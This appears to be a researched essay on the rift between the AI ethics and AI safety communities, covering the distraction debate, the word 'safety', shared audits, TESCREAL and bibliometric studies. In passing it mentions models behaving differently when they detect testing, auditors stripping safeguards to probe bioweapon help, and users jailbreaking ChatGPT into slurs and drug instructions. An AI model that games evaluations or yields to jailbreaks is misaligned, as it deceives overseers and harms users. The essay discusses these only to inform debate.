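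Hinton also drew criticism from people who shared his concern. In July 2023 Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, wrote in The Boston Globe that they applauded his decision to leave Google but that "rhetoric like this should be avoided". They took the risks from future systems very seriously, but thought that Hinton's way of ranking the concerns could divert attention from present harms. They thought that playing down those harms helped only the companies, which said they wanted regulation and then resisted particular proposals, such as letting people seek redress for data theft.

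### The word "safety"

Yudkowsky's complaint about language comes closer to claiming that present-harm concerns displace work on catastrophic risk. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes him as saying that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to use it for fair loans are different problems and need different names. By then, the US AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, Google had moved most of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, and the ethnic mix of people in AI-generated pictures had become a safety question.

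Yudkowsky describes the problem very narrowly in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A system could meet that standard even if it discriminated in every loan decision.

When "safety" covers both present harms and catastrophic risk, a company can report progress on safety because its chatbot insults fewer people, and a safety institute can spend its budget on privacy. Money and credit could then move away from catastrophic risk without anyone deciding to move them. This is plausible, but neither Yudkowsky nor Albergotti points to any money that moved this way. Yudkowsky also guesses that people who work on bias are stretching the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He has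 no better evidence for that motive than the critics have when they accuse AI companies of inventing catastrophic risks to avoid regulation.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti the opposite account. She said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had defined safety broadly from the start, and that Britain tried to narrow the definition when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. She had also argued openly in Science that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights and democracy, so her position does not look like a covert attempt to stop other safety work.

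The safety community itself helped broaden the term "AI safety". People who feared extinction adopted it around 2015, and at least one long-standing member remembers this as an attempt to gain respectability by including ordinary problems, such as self-driving cars that crash. When the term became too broad for them, some switched to "alignment" or "existential safety". Yudkowsky promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which never caught on.

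*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the broad meaning on principle. If the field consists of all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI, then work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with its traditional topics. This is a good argument about what the word should mean, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's practical worry, since a sensible definition could still make it harder to raise money for work on extinction risk.

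Albergotti also worries about institutions. He asks readers to imagine that the American agency responsible for physical safety at work also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. But that is a reason to give the problems to separate agencies, which governments could do whatever they call the problems. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, advised simply saying "deepfakes" when you mean deepfakes.

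### The reputation of "safety" in Washington

In March 2024 a federal advisory committee on AI discussed what "safety" should include. One attendee told Albergotti that the word might come to stand for what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as black men, and the venture capitalist Mike Solana complained that confusion over the word "safety" helped people obsessed with diversity programmes.

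Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in 2025 that concerns about ethics had already made people less receptive to concerns about extinction, rather than the other way round. The Trump administration and many people in Congress had become hostile to the word "safety". He thought these people were very willing to talk about extinction once somebody had the chance to explain it, but that the word made it hard to get them to listen. The British government had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in February of that year.

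This is the clearest version of the reverse distraction claim because it is specific about who stopped listening and why. But opponents of regulation had other reasons not to listen. David Sacks objected to the warnings themselves, Marc Andreessen objected to the rules that might follow from them, and California's Senate Bill 1047 failed even though it dealt with catastrophes rather than bias. A safety movement with no connection to ethics would probably have met most of the same resistance, although the connection may well have made it worse.

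Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, is more optimistic about Washington. He has talked to elected officials since mid-2023, and finds that they respond far better to frank conversation about superintelligence than when people try to redirect them to deepfakes. At one dinner, other guests brought up terrorists who use AI, and a sitting official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. Officials who have dinner with people "concerned about AI" are not a random sample, but President Trump's decision to sign voluntary safety standards with AI companies in September 2026 also suggests that dislike of the word did not permanently rule out the subject.

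### Fixing one fault at a time

Some people in the safety community also worry that work on present harms makes it easier to keep building dangerous systems. A racist answer or an invented court case gives the public a reason to distrust AI companies. When a company fixes these faults, its product becomes more useful and investors put in more money. After several rounds, people may accept any new model that lacks the familiar faults, even though nobody has worked out how to control a machine much more capable than its makers.

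Soares supports part of this argument. He says that the remedies for superintelligence differ greatly from those for deepfakes, or even for AI-enabled bioterrorism, and that the world is extremely unlikely to arrive at an adequate response by accident while dealing with other problems. He has watched friends in policy draw attention to such problems for years, and as far as he can tell this has achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. But he mainly criticises people who fear extinction and talk instead about job losses or data centres' water use because it sounds less alarming. The safety community chose to emphasise those subjects, so he can't blame the ethics community for the result.

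The argument also holds only if fixing faults speeds up development more than rules and lawsuits slow it down. A company that has to pay artists for its training data, or let outsiders audit its hiring software, has less money and time for the next model. Meredith Whittaker and "Stochastic Parrots" both call for more than fixing a few faults and carrying on. The same objection applies to alignment research. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made chatbots polite and helpful enough to sell.

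### Few tests in this direction

Researchers have tested the claim that present-harm concerns hold back work on catastrophic risk much less than the opposite claim. The two preliminary studies that Häggström cites both examined whether attention to safety had harmed AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines the divide between the fields, but the "distraction argument" it describes is only that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. The complaint it reports against AI ethics is that the field's recommendations may not be practicable.

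Survey experiments give some indication of how headlines about present harms affect concern about extinction. But no study seems to have offered legislators the same proposal under different names, or tracked a safety institute's spending after its remit grew to include bias. The evidence on Washington is mostly impressions from people such as Mowshowitz and Soares, who want politicians to act on extinction risk.

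## The view that the two concerns support each other

Max Tegmark compared the two concerns to cancer and stroke prevention, but claimed only that society can work on both. Others who want the communities to cooperate make the stronger claim that the two concerns support each other. A cigarette tax prevents some cancers and some strokes because smoking causes both, but a newspaper series about cancer wouldn't necessarily make anyone worry more about strokes.

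Calls for cooperation over AI often conflate three claims: that work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk can coexist, that the two problems share causes and remedies, and that attention to one raises attention to the other. Only the third, which describes spillover, the opposite of displacement, directly contradicts the distraction claim. Even if present harms and catastrophic risk had all the same causes, a legislature might still drop a bill on hiring software to hold hearings on superintelligence.

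### Room for both

Sætra and Danaher (2023) argue in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that addressing both kinds of risk is ordinary risk management. Companies routinely prepare for both frequent small losses and rare disasters. They place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. In a tentative grid for AI, Sætra and Danaher rate human extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact. They compare the dispute to a meeting at a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether a carbon-intensive business has a future, and a competent board would plan for both.

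The comparison shows that nobody has to ignore one concern to address the other. But the board controls a single budget and can give orders to both executives, while nobody has that authority over the two AI communities. Sætra and Danaher also concede that some critics would refuse to fill in the grid, because deciding which risks to list is already a political choice. They doubt that Emily Bender, who has called people worried about extinction "not natural allies", would take part.

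Some of the disagreement may come from unclear terms. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to mix together four different questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem now.

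Clearer terms would not end every dispute. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the wish to prevent extreme outcomes is in tension with the wish to work on well-understood problems, and that this tension may be a main cause of the divide.

### Causes in common

Once researchers separate those four questions, they can see that both communities had neglected the lasting effects of systems already in use. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice from today's algorithms could make inequality permanent, and how products that need large amounts of data might change what people expect of privacy. They did most of their own research in this area because so few others worked on it.

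Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called the divide a mistake. They thought that people who worry about advanced AI should take an interest in current research, policies and collaborations, because these could shape what happens later, and that people who work on immediate problems could use the other community's forecasts and contingency planning. This gives each side a reason to read the other's work, but sharing work may not bring either side any public attention.

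The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns more closely in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock. For example, deepfakes might lead voters to distrust genuine recordings, while public services come to depend on software that officials can't inspect or switch off. A large cyberattack could then do damage that a healthier society would have recovered from. If catastrophe comes this way, fighting deepfakes is one way of working on existential risk.

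This argument is much weaker when applied to the decisive kind of catastrophe. Nate Soares could accept all of it and still say that honest elections and well-run public services would not stop a machine far more capable than people. How much the two problems have in common therefore depends partly on which kind of catastrophe one expects.

Others see corporate power as the shared problem. In a 2023 essay addressed mainly to the safety community, a writer whose field was solar geoengineering argued that both kinds of harm come from a few companies that make decisions for everyone without oversight. He argued that if their systems are merely "stochastic parrots", talk of superintelligence gives the companies an excuse for the harm those systems do, and that if superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's life. Either way, he wanted a broad coalition to slow the companies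 down, reduce the hype and subject their plans to public scrutiny. He pointed out that much smaller coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for a decade.

This argument is persuasive about whom campaigners should put pressure on, but less persuasive about what causes the problems. An unaccountable company may release both a biased model and a dangerous one, yet learning how to remove the bias does not teach engineers how to control the dangerous model. Oversight of companies would also do little about a government that uses AI exactly as it intends, as in The Nation's account of the Israeli army's targeting software.

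The two fields also share some technical problems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on how to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm. The paper was about near-future systems, but Amodei thought the same problems would matter for advanced ones, and people in both camps praised it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance.

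### A shared remedy: independent audits

Sætra and Danaher suggest that even hostile critics might cooperate on a few policies, such as auditing algorithms and banning military uses of AI. They take the idea from Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people accept a rule without agreeing on why it is right, as countries did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

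Suppose a law required every company that releases a large AI model to let independent auditors examine it. To look for discrimination, an auditor could submit the same job application under different names and compare the scores. The auditor could also ask where the training data came from and what the company paid the people who labelled it. The ethics community has wanted to know these things for years. For the safety community, the auditor could switch off the model's safeguards and see how much it helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, or check whether it behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

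These tests have little in common, but the auditors who run them need nearly the same powers. The law would have to give auditors a right of access, stop the company from choosing or dismissing them, and protect employees who talk to them. It would also have to let auditors publish their findings and allow a regulator to act on those findings. Companies are likely to resist all of this, and each community would have a better chance of winning these powers with the other's support.

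A joint agency would also cost less than two separate ones, but the two kinds of work could still compete for its budget. Suppose, using invented figures, that maintaining access to the companies costs $40 million a year, and that tests for bias and tests for dangerous capabilities cost $30 million each. Two separate agencies would cost $140 million, and a joint one $100 million. But if parliament gave the joint agency only $80 million, it would have $40 million for tests that cost $60 million, and every extra test for bias would mean fewer tests for dangerous capabilities.

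The two communities might also want audits at different times. An audit before release reveals little about how an employer will later use the model to reject applicants, so the ethics community would want auditors to visit employers too. The safety community might want audits to start during training, in case a model is dangerous before release. A law that allowed only one inspection would have to favour one community over the other.

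### Whether attention spreads

Baum made an early version of the spillover claim. He called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists", and thought that each benefits when the other persuades AI researchers to care about how their work affects society. In his view, the more important division was between researchers who want to benefit society and those who pursue AI for its intellectual interest alone.

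Baum expected that people who learn to care about how today's AI affects society would keep caring as the systems become more powerful, and that some would come to worry about future generations. He also expected lawyers and officials who deal with current AI to gain knowledge they could use later. He advised advocates to emphasise present problems in many cases, because researchers and politicians find them easier to take seriously.

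These mechanisms mostly describe how attention to present harms could help with catastrophic risk, so they answer the reverse distraction claim better than the distraction claim. Baum says much less about how a speech about extinction would help someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm. He also expects these effects but does not test for them.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a similar hope. The safety community used to fear that ordinary worries about AI would push existential risk out of legislation. Now some advocates think that worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance may get legislators to consider existential risk. Ideas have already spread from one field to the other. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety researchers responded to criticism by taking up broader subjects, including AI governance and the safety of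 whole systems rather than models alone.

When a team published survey experiments on the distraction claim in 2025, Arvind Narayanan admitted that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, not because of the experiments, and had said so in talks and on podcasts.

Narayanan distinguished between two versions of the claim. The first, which the experiments tested, is that a person who reads about extinction becomes less worried about bias. The second is about the coalitions of advocates who try to influence policy. It could be true even if the first is false, since voters might care about both concerns while legislators met only the lobbyists for one. Narayanan did not think that the second version had come true either. He saw many examples, going back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, of the two coalitions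 benefiting from each other even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

His change of mind is notable because he had no obvious stake in defending the safety community. But his evidence on coalitions is a set of examples, and an executive order that covers both concerns doesn't show what the ethics community would have obtained on its own.

### The argument about status

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the distraction claim is about scarce attention. If it were, he argues, people would also complain that talk of health-care reform distracts from climate change, but hardly anyone does. People also don't say that stories about police incompetence distract from police corruption. When articles about one of these police topics attract readers, editors are likely to commission more about the other and fewer about some unrelated subject.

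Byrnes thinks AI is different because of who the advocates are. The people who complain about police incompetence usually also complain about police corruption, so a television interview with one of them helps both causes. In AI, the best-known advocates are rivals. A government that acts against extinction risk implies that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right and Timnit Gebru was wrong. Audiences may then trust Yudkowsky more and Gebru less on other subjects, and present harms would get less attention because she is their most prominent advocate. Byrnes does not claim that anyone consciously reasons this way.

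He advises people who share his fear of extinction to argue for work on that risk, but never to argue that it should replace work on present harms. He also wants them to publicise that people on both the left and the right take the risk seriously, so that it does not seem to be only one group's concern.

One reader objected that Byrnes had chosen the wrong comparison. To someone who thinks extinction by AI is absurd, the better comparison is between police corruption and police officers possessed by demons. A police reformer who keeps getting asked about demons in interviews could reasonably call them a distraction without being motivated by status. The same reader thought Gebru opposes the safety community because she believes it does more harm than good, which is a disagreement about facts.

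Another reader pointed out that newspapers assign reporters to particular subjects, so a technology reporter who writes about extinction probably drops another technology story. Byrnes replied that far more reporters covered Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022 than before. Both may be right, since an editor has a fixed number of reporters on any given day but can hire more over a year.

Byrnes tried to explain the distraction claim away, but his account partly supports it. If Yudkowsky takes a place on a news programme that would otherwise have gone to Gebru, present harms lose some coverage. This is close to Bender's complaint about whom the press listens to.

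### Policies that pull apart

Some measures against catastrophe could make present harms worse.

| Policy | Possible benefit for catastrophic risk | Possible cost for present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict open models, whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) anyone can download | Fewer people can remove a dangerous model's safeguards, and nobody can recall weights after release | Independent researchers lose a way to look for bias, and small firms depend more on large ones |
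| License only a few developers | Regulators have fewer laboratories to watch, and fewer companies race one another | The chosen companies gain more power over workers, customers and public debate |
| Track computing power and monitor users | Officials can find secret training projects and people who seek help with weapons | Governments and companies gain new means of surveillance |
| Keep hazardous research secret | Fewer people learn how to build or misuse dangerous systems | Outsiders cannot check what companies claim about their products |

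The severity of these conflicts depends on the details. A government could restrict open models and still give approved researchers access to the weights. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre without reading anyone's messages. Byrnes thinks international tracking of large training projects might even help against disinformation and copyright infringement. But if a small office could one day train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor many ordinary computers, and that surveillance would be hard to limit.

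The table also doesn't divide the communities neatly. Zvi Mowshowitz sees little conflict between measures against present harms and measures against extinction, apart from limited resources and some quick fixes that would fail on more capable systems. He finds sharper conflicts among people who fear catastrophe. Those who worry that a dictator will use AI want to spread power widely, but that could make it harder to stop someone from building an AI that nobody controls. A safety researcher who fears a dictator may dislike having a few licensed companies as much as Meredith Whittaker would.

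Some safety advocates reply that a halt to development would serve everyone, because it would also give society time to deal with job loss and other disruption. A halt would delay new harms, but it would not help people already harmed by existing systems unless governments also acted on those systems. The Future of Life Institute's proposed pause would have left existing systems on the market.

Even where the same policies serve both concerns, a foundation with a fixed budget for AI still has to decide how to divide it. But Baum observes that for donors who care most about the distant future, advanced AI competes with nuclear war and global warming rather than with biased software.

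Calls for unity also have drawbacks. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* proposes shared research programmes and venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also favour cooperation on particular problems, but they doubt that merging the communities would be feasible or even desirable, because separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would dilute. They warn that if the two sides share a conference but avoid their disagreements, the sides can appear united while each carries on as before. Either side can then mention the other's concerns as cover for keeping its own priorities.

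Stix and Maas give a similar warning about their own proposal. A quick compromise on one policy might cut short a discussion that would have led both communities to a better policy. Worse, the communities might agree only that companies should develop AI responsibly, a principle so vague that they would have given up their argument without gaining a policy.

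## How the communities describe each other, and how often they engage

Cooperation also depends on whether the two communities can get along. In a November 2022 talk, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI, said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who quotes the remark, thinks it is exaggerated but truer than he would like.

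Even a long list of insults is weak evidence of how most researchers behave. Two recent studies of several thousand papers provide better evidence.

### Realism and motive

Many ethics researchers describe the safety community's fears as fantasy. In a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called existential risk "just science fiction". Meredith Whittaker called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Bristow and colleagues list other terms that safety researchers resent, including "fetish", "pseudo-religious" and "wishful-worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

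Safety researchers complain in return that ethics researchers refuse to see what AI can do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the label "AI capability deniers" as an example. Safety researchers also object that people who joke that language models are "spicy autocorrect" avoid the question of whether such models could become the basis of autonomous agents. Some see working only on today's harms as rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

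Häggström replies to the charge of science fiction that someone in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969. That is true, but people in 1920 also imagined many things that never happened, so how strange a forecast sounds is a poor guide to whether it will come true. The ethics community has better objections, which give safety researchers more to respond to than "ghost story" does. According to Bristow and colleagues, members of the ethics community complain that safety researchers attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons and don't explain how AI would kill everyone.

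Each side also attributes the other's views to something other than the evidence. Some ethics researchers say that the safety community has "hijacked" the conversation and helps to recruit students for the companies that do the harm, and some also say that extinction warnings serve those companies. Häggström offers psychological explanations of why ethics researchers dismiss existential risk. They may have opened their talks with a Terminator joke so often that they came to believe the subject was silly. He also says that many of them see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and a disaster that kills everybody equally does not fit that view.

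Häggström calls this the most speculative part of his essay. He turns to psychology because he thinks ethics researchers rarely give reasons for dismissing the risk, and give weak ones when they do. His typical example is a panel debate he took part in. Richards and colleagues did give a reason: a machine would depend on human workers until long after people had noticed the danger. Häggström might well reject it, but he would need an argument about chip factories and power stations to do so. He is fairer than most in also blaming his own side. He says safety researchers who talk about people living millions of years from now may have given others the impression that the matter is not urgent.

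### Morals and membership

Ethics researchers also criticize the makeup of the safety community, which they describe as a closed group of highly educated, mostly white men from affluent and secular backgrounds who mistake their own priorities for humanity's. Emily Bender wrote that AI will probably not hurt such elites until it has hurt everyone else.

Ethics researchers also resent the way safety researchers have treated them. Bristow and colleagues report that some people in the safety community have dismissed present harms as politically one-sided "pet issues" or treated complaints about those harms as a fight over status, and that others have gloated about their own media coverage. Safety researchers also complain that colleagues punish them, socially and professionally, for raising serious concerns in good faith.

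A newcomer can learn from these lists what the grievances are, but not how many people hold them. Bristow and colleagues say they are describing stereotypes, and think both the press and social media overstate the conflict.

### The TESCREAL critique

The most severe moral criticism concerns the ancestry of the safety community's ideas. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as one bundle:

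- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings with technology
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to accelerate beyond human understanding
- cosmism, which hopes that intelligence will spread through space
- rationalism, here an online community that tries to improve its members' reasoning
- effective altruism
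- longtermism.

Research into these ideologies is a large part of Gebru's work. Time describes it as one of two tracks at her institute, DAIR, alongside research on the poorly paid workers behind AI systems.

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They asked why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the web page introducing the paper, notes that chief executives promise utopia "any day now" and that Sam Altman has put the price at seven trillion dollars.

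Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to the seven movements, and the movements to twentieth-century British and American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety.

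Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, says that AI's "boosters and doomers", the people racing to build AGI and the people warning about it, have common origins. In a 2024 podcast, Torres predicted that safety researchers who now want to slow AI down would join the race as soon as they thought someone had solved alignment. Häggström admits there are some signs of this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction and carried on racing, and until about 2022 safety researchers hardly dared to propose a slowdown for fear of sounding like Luddites.

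Some critics object that the TESCREAL label covers too much. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether it is informative at all. Marc Andreessen, who wants AI as fast as possible, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Gebru wrote that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". Two months earlier, Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause. A label applied to both men does not help predict whether someone wants to speed AI up or slow it down, which is what a legislator would most need to know.

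Bristow and colleagues report a second reply, from people inside and outside the safety community, that trying to prevent a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe. An idea's origins are a poor test of its merit. Doctors are right to keep using randomised trials even though Ronald Fisher, who did much to establish them, was a committed eugenicist. Gebru and Torres can answer that the attitudes have survived along with the ideas, but to show that, they would need evidence of what safety researchers believe now. Bristow and colleagues note that even the critics are uncertain how many AI researchers and developers endorse these ideologies. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, adds that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

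The recommendation at the end of the paper doesn't depend on the history it gives. Someone who has never heard of Huxley could still oppose AGI on the grounds that nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything. Like Gebru, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want companies to stop building towards superintelligence, though each side thinks the other's reasons are badly wrong.

### An ethnographer's account

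*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), also published in First Monday, gives a calmer description. It examines how members of the safety community come to share ideas about what is true and important. It identifies effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself as the community's three core ideas. These spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes.

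A newcomer could go through all of this without meeting an ethics researcher or hearing one criticized. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also argues that safety researchers built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. The ethics community works largely through universities and their conferences, so the two groups had few chances to meet.

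Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that there is little comparable work on AI ethics. Readers can therefore find a detailed account of how someone becomes a safety researcher, but not of how someone becomes an ethics researcher or which beliefs the ethics community rewards. This gap makes the safety community look more unusual than the ethics community, whether or not it is.

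### Common opponents

Some opponents want to hear less from both communities. Accelerationists such as Andreessen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun worry that caution and regulation will hold back a technology that could do enormous good. Critics call people who fear extinction "doomers" and call work on fairness "woke AI". In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

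"Doomer" is a loose term. Torres uses it too, and Transformer writes that a "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI, which many doomers would now like to stop.

Häggström finds examples of each pair of the three camps siding against the third. In the June 2023 debate, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued together against Bengio and Max Tegmark. Torres groups the safety community with the accelerationists. Häggström wants ethics and safety to join forces against accelerationism. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote two weeks after the release of ChatGPT that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them should get on the same side. Users had already tricked the chatbot into producing racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine, and Alexander concluded that the leading companies did not know how to control their systems.

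Some critics fit none of the camps. In 2026, two long-standing advocates of technological progress complained in Breakthrough Journal about the debate's "psychodramas and corporate conspiracies". They think concern about existential risk has diverted attention from the ways people might misuse AI. This resembles the distraction claim, but one of their main examples of a neglected danger is another catastrophe, a nuclear war that AI helps to start, which might kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction.

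### How often papers engage with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how often researchers in each community discuss the other in print. They gathered 3,555 papers released up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are all those published since 2018 at FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted entirely to it, so they took 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

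A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, so each paper falls into one of four modes depending on whether each score is high or low. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not get.

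| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers count as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone who publishes a faster way to test hiring software for bias has no reason to mention rogue AI, but the paper still counts as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing.

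Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and they account for 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some argue that fears of losing control depend on AI systems working, when many systems in use do not. Others argue that the focus on future threats hides harm that AI has already done. But a paper is classed as confrontational if it discusses the other field at length without combining the two sets of concerns, so a courteous critique counts the same as an attack on someone's character, and a brief hostile remark in a footnote is not counted.

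The papers that engage with the other community do so mainly over values. Safety researchers train models to follow human preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 37.5% deal with this kind of training, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. Some bridging papers use the same methods to study which moral views a model should reflect. No bridging or confrontational paper is about making models robust against attack, but a fifth of disengaged papers are.

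Even researchers who engage seldom reject a concern outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model to classify how the 163 papers outside the disengaged group treat particular risks and remedies. The model judged that papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of 1,254 cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in 1.4%. Nobody independently checked these judgments.

The researchers did check the main scores, on 272 papers. At first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect). They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they were persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are therefore not an independent test. The sample also included only 100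 papers that the model had classified as disengaged. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, up to about 3% of the others could be wrong. That is roughly 100 papers, which is a lot compared with a total of 163. The exact counts in the three small groups are therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that most papers ignore the other field is safe.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied collaboration. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of each field, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They then mapped the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of those papers as a network, linking any two who had written a paper together.

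They found that 83.1% of the co-authorship ties join two people in the same community. Their figures imply that about 47 of every 100 ties are between safety researchers, 36 are between ethics researchers, and 17 are between the two groups. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half the ties would be within a community.

To check that the result was not due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of artificial network, called null models. In one, they kept every tie but shuffled the researchers' field labels. In the other, they rearranged the ties at random but kept each researcher's number of ties the same. The real network was more divided than either kind.

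The division is probably real, but 83.1% exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller assign researchers to a field using the same papers that create the ties, so two people who write a fairness paper together both move towards the ethics side. The artificial networks lack this link because their labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller also interpret the figure as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one subject, although 51% of the researchers in the network have a mixed record. Every tie between the two fields must involve somebody with a mixed record, because a paper shared by a safety researcher and an ethics researcher falls outside the field of at least one of them.

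The paper's other main result is described as about 5% of papers carrying more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about researchers. The best-connected 5% of researchers lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few people with many co-authors connect researchers throughout the network, so their importance is hardly specific to links between ethics and safety.

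The ethics researchers are not a tight group either. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. Among pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are that close, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled but slightly more than among pairs of ethics researchers.

Both studies also depend on how one separates ethics from safety. The safety papers include a good deal of work on jailbreaks and unreliable models, which has little to do with extinction. If AI safety covers all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, the definition discussed in *What Is AI Safety?*, then the ethics papers are safety papers too, and there is no division between the two fields to measure.

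### Hostility, separation and displacement

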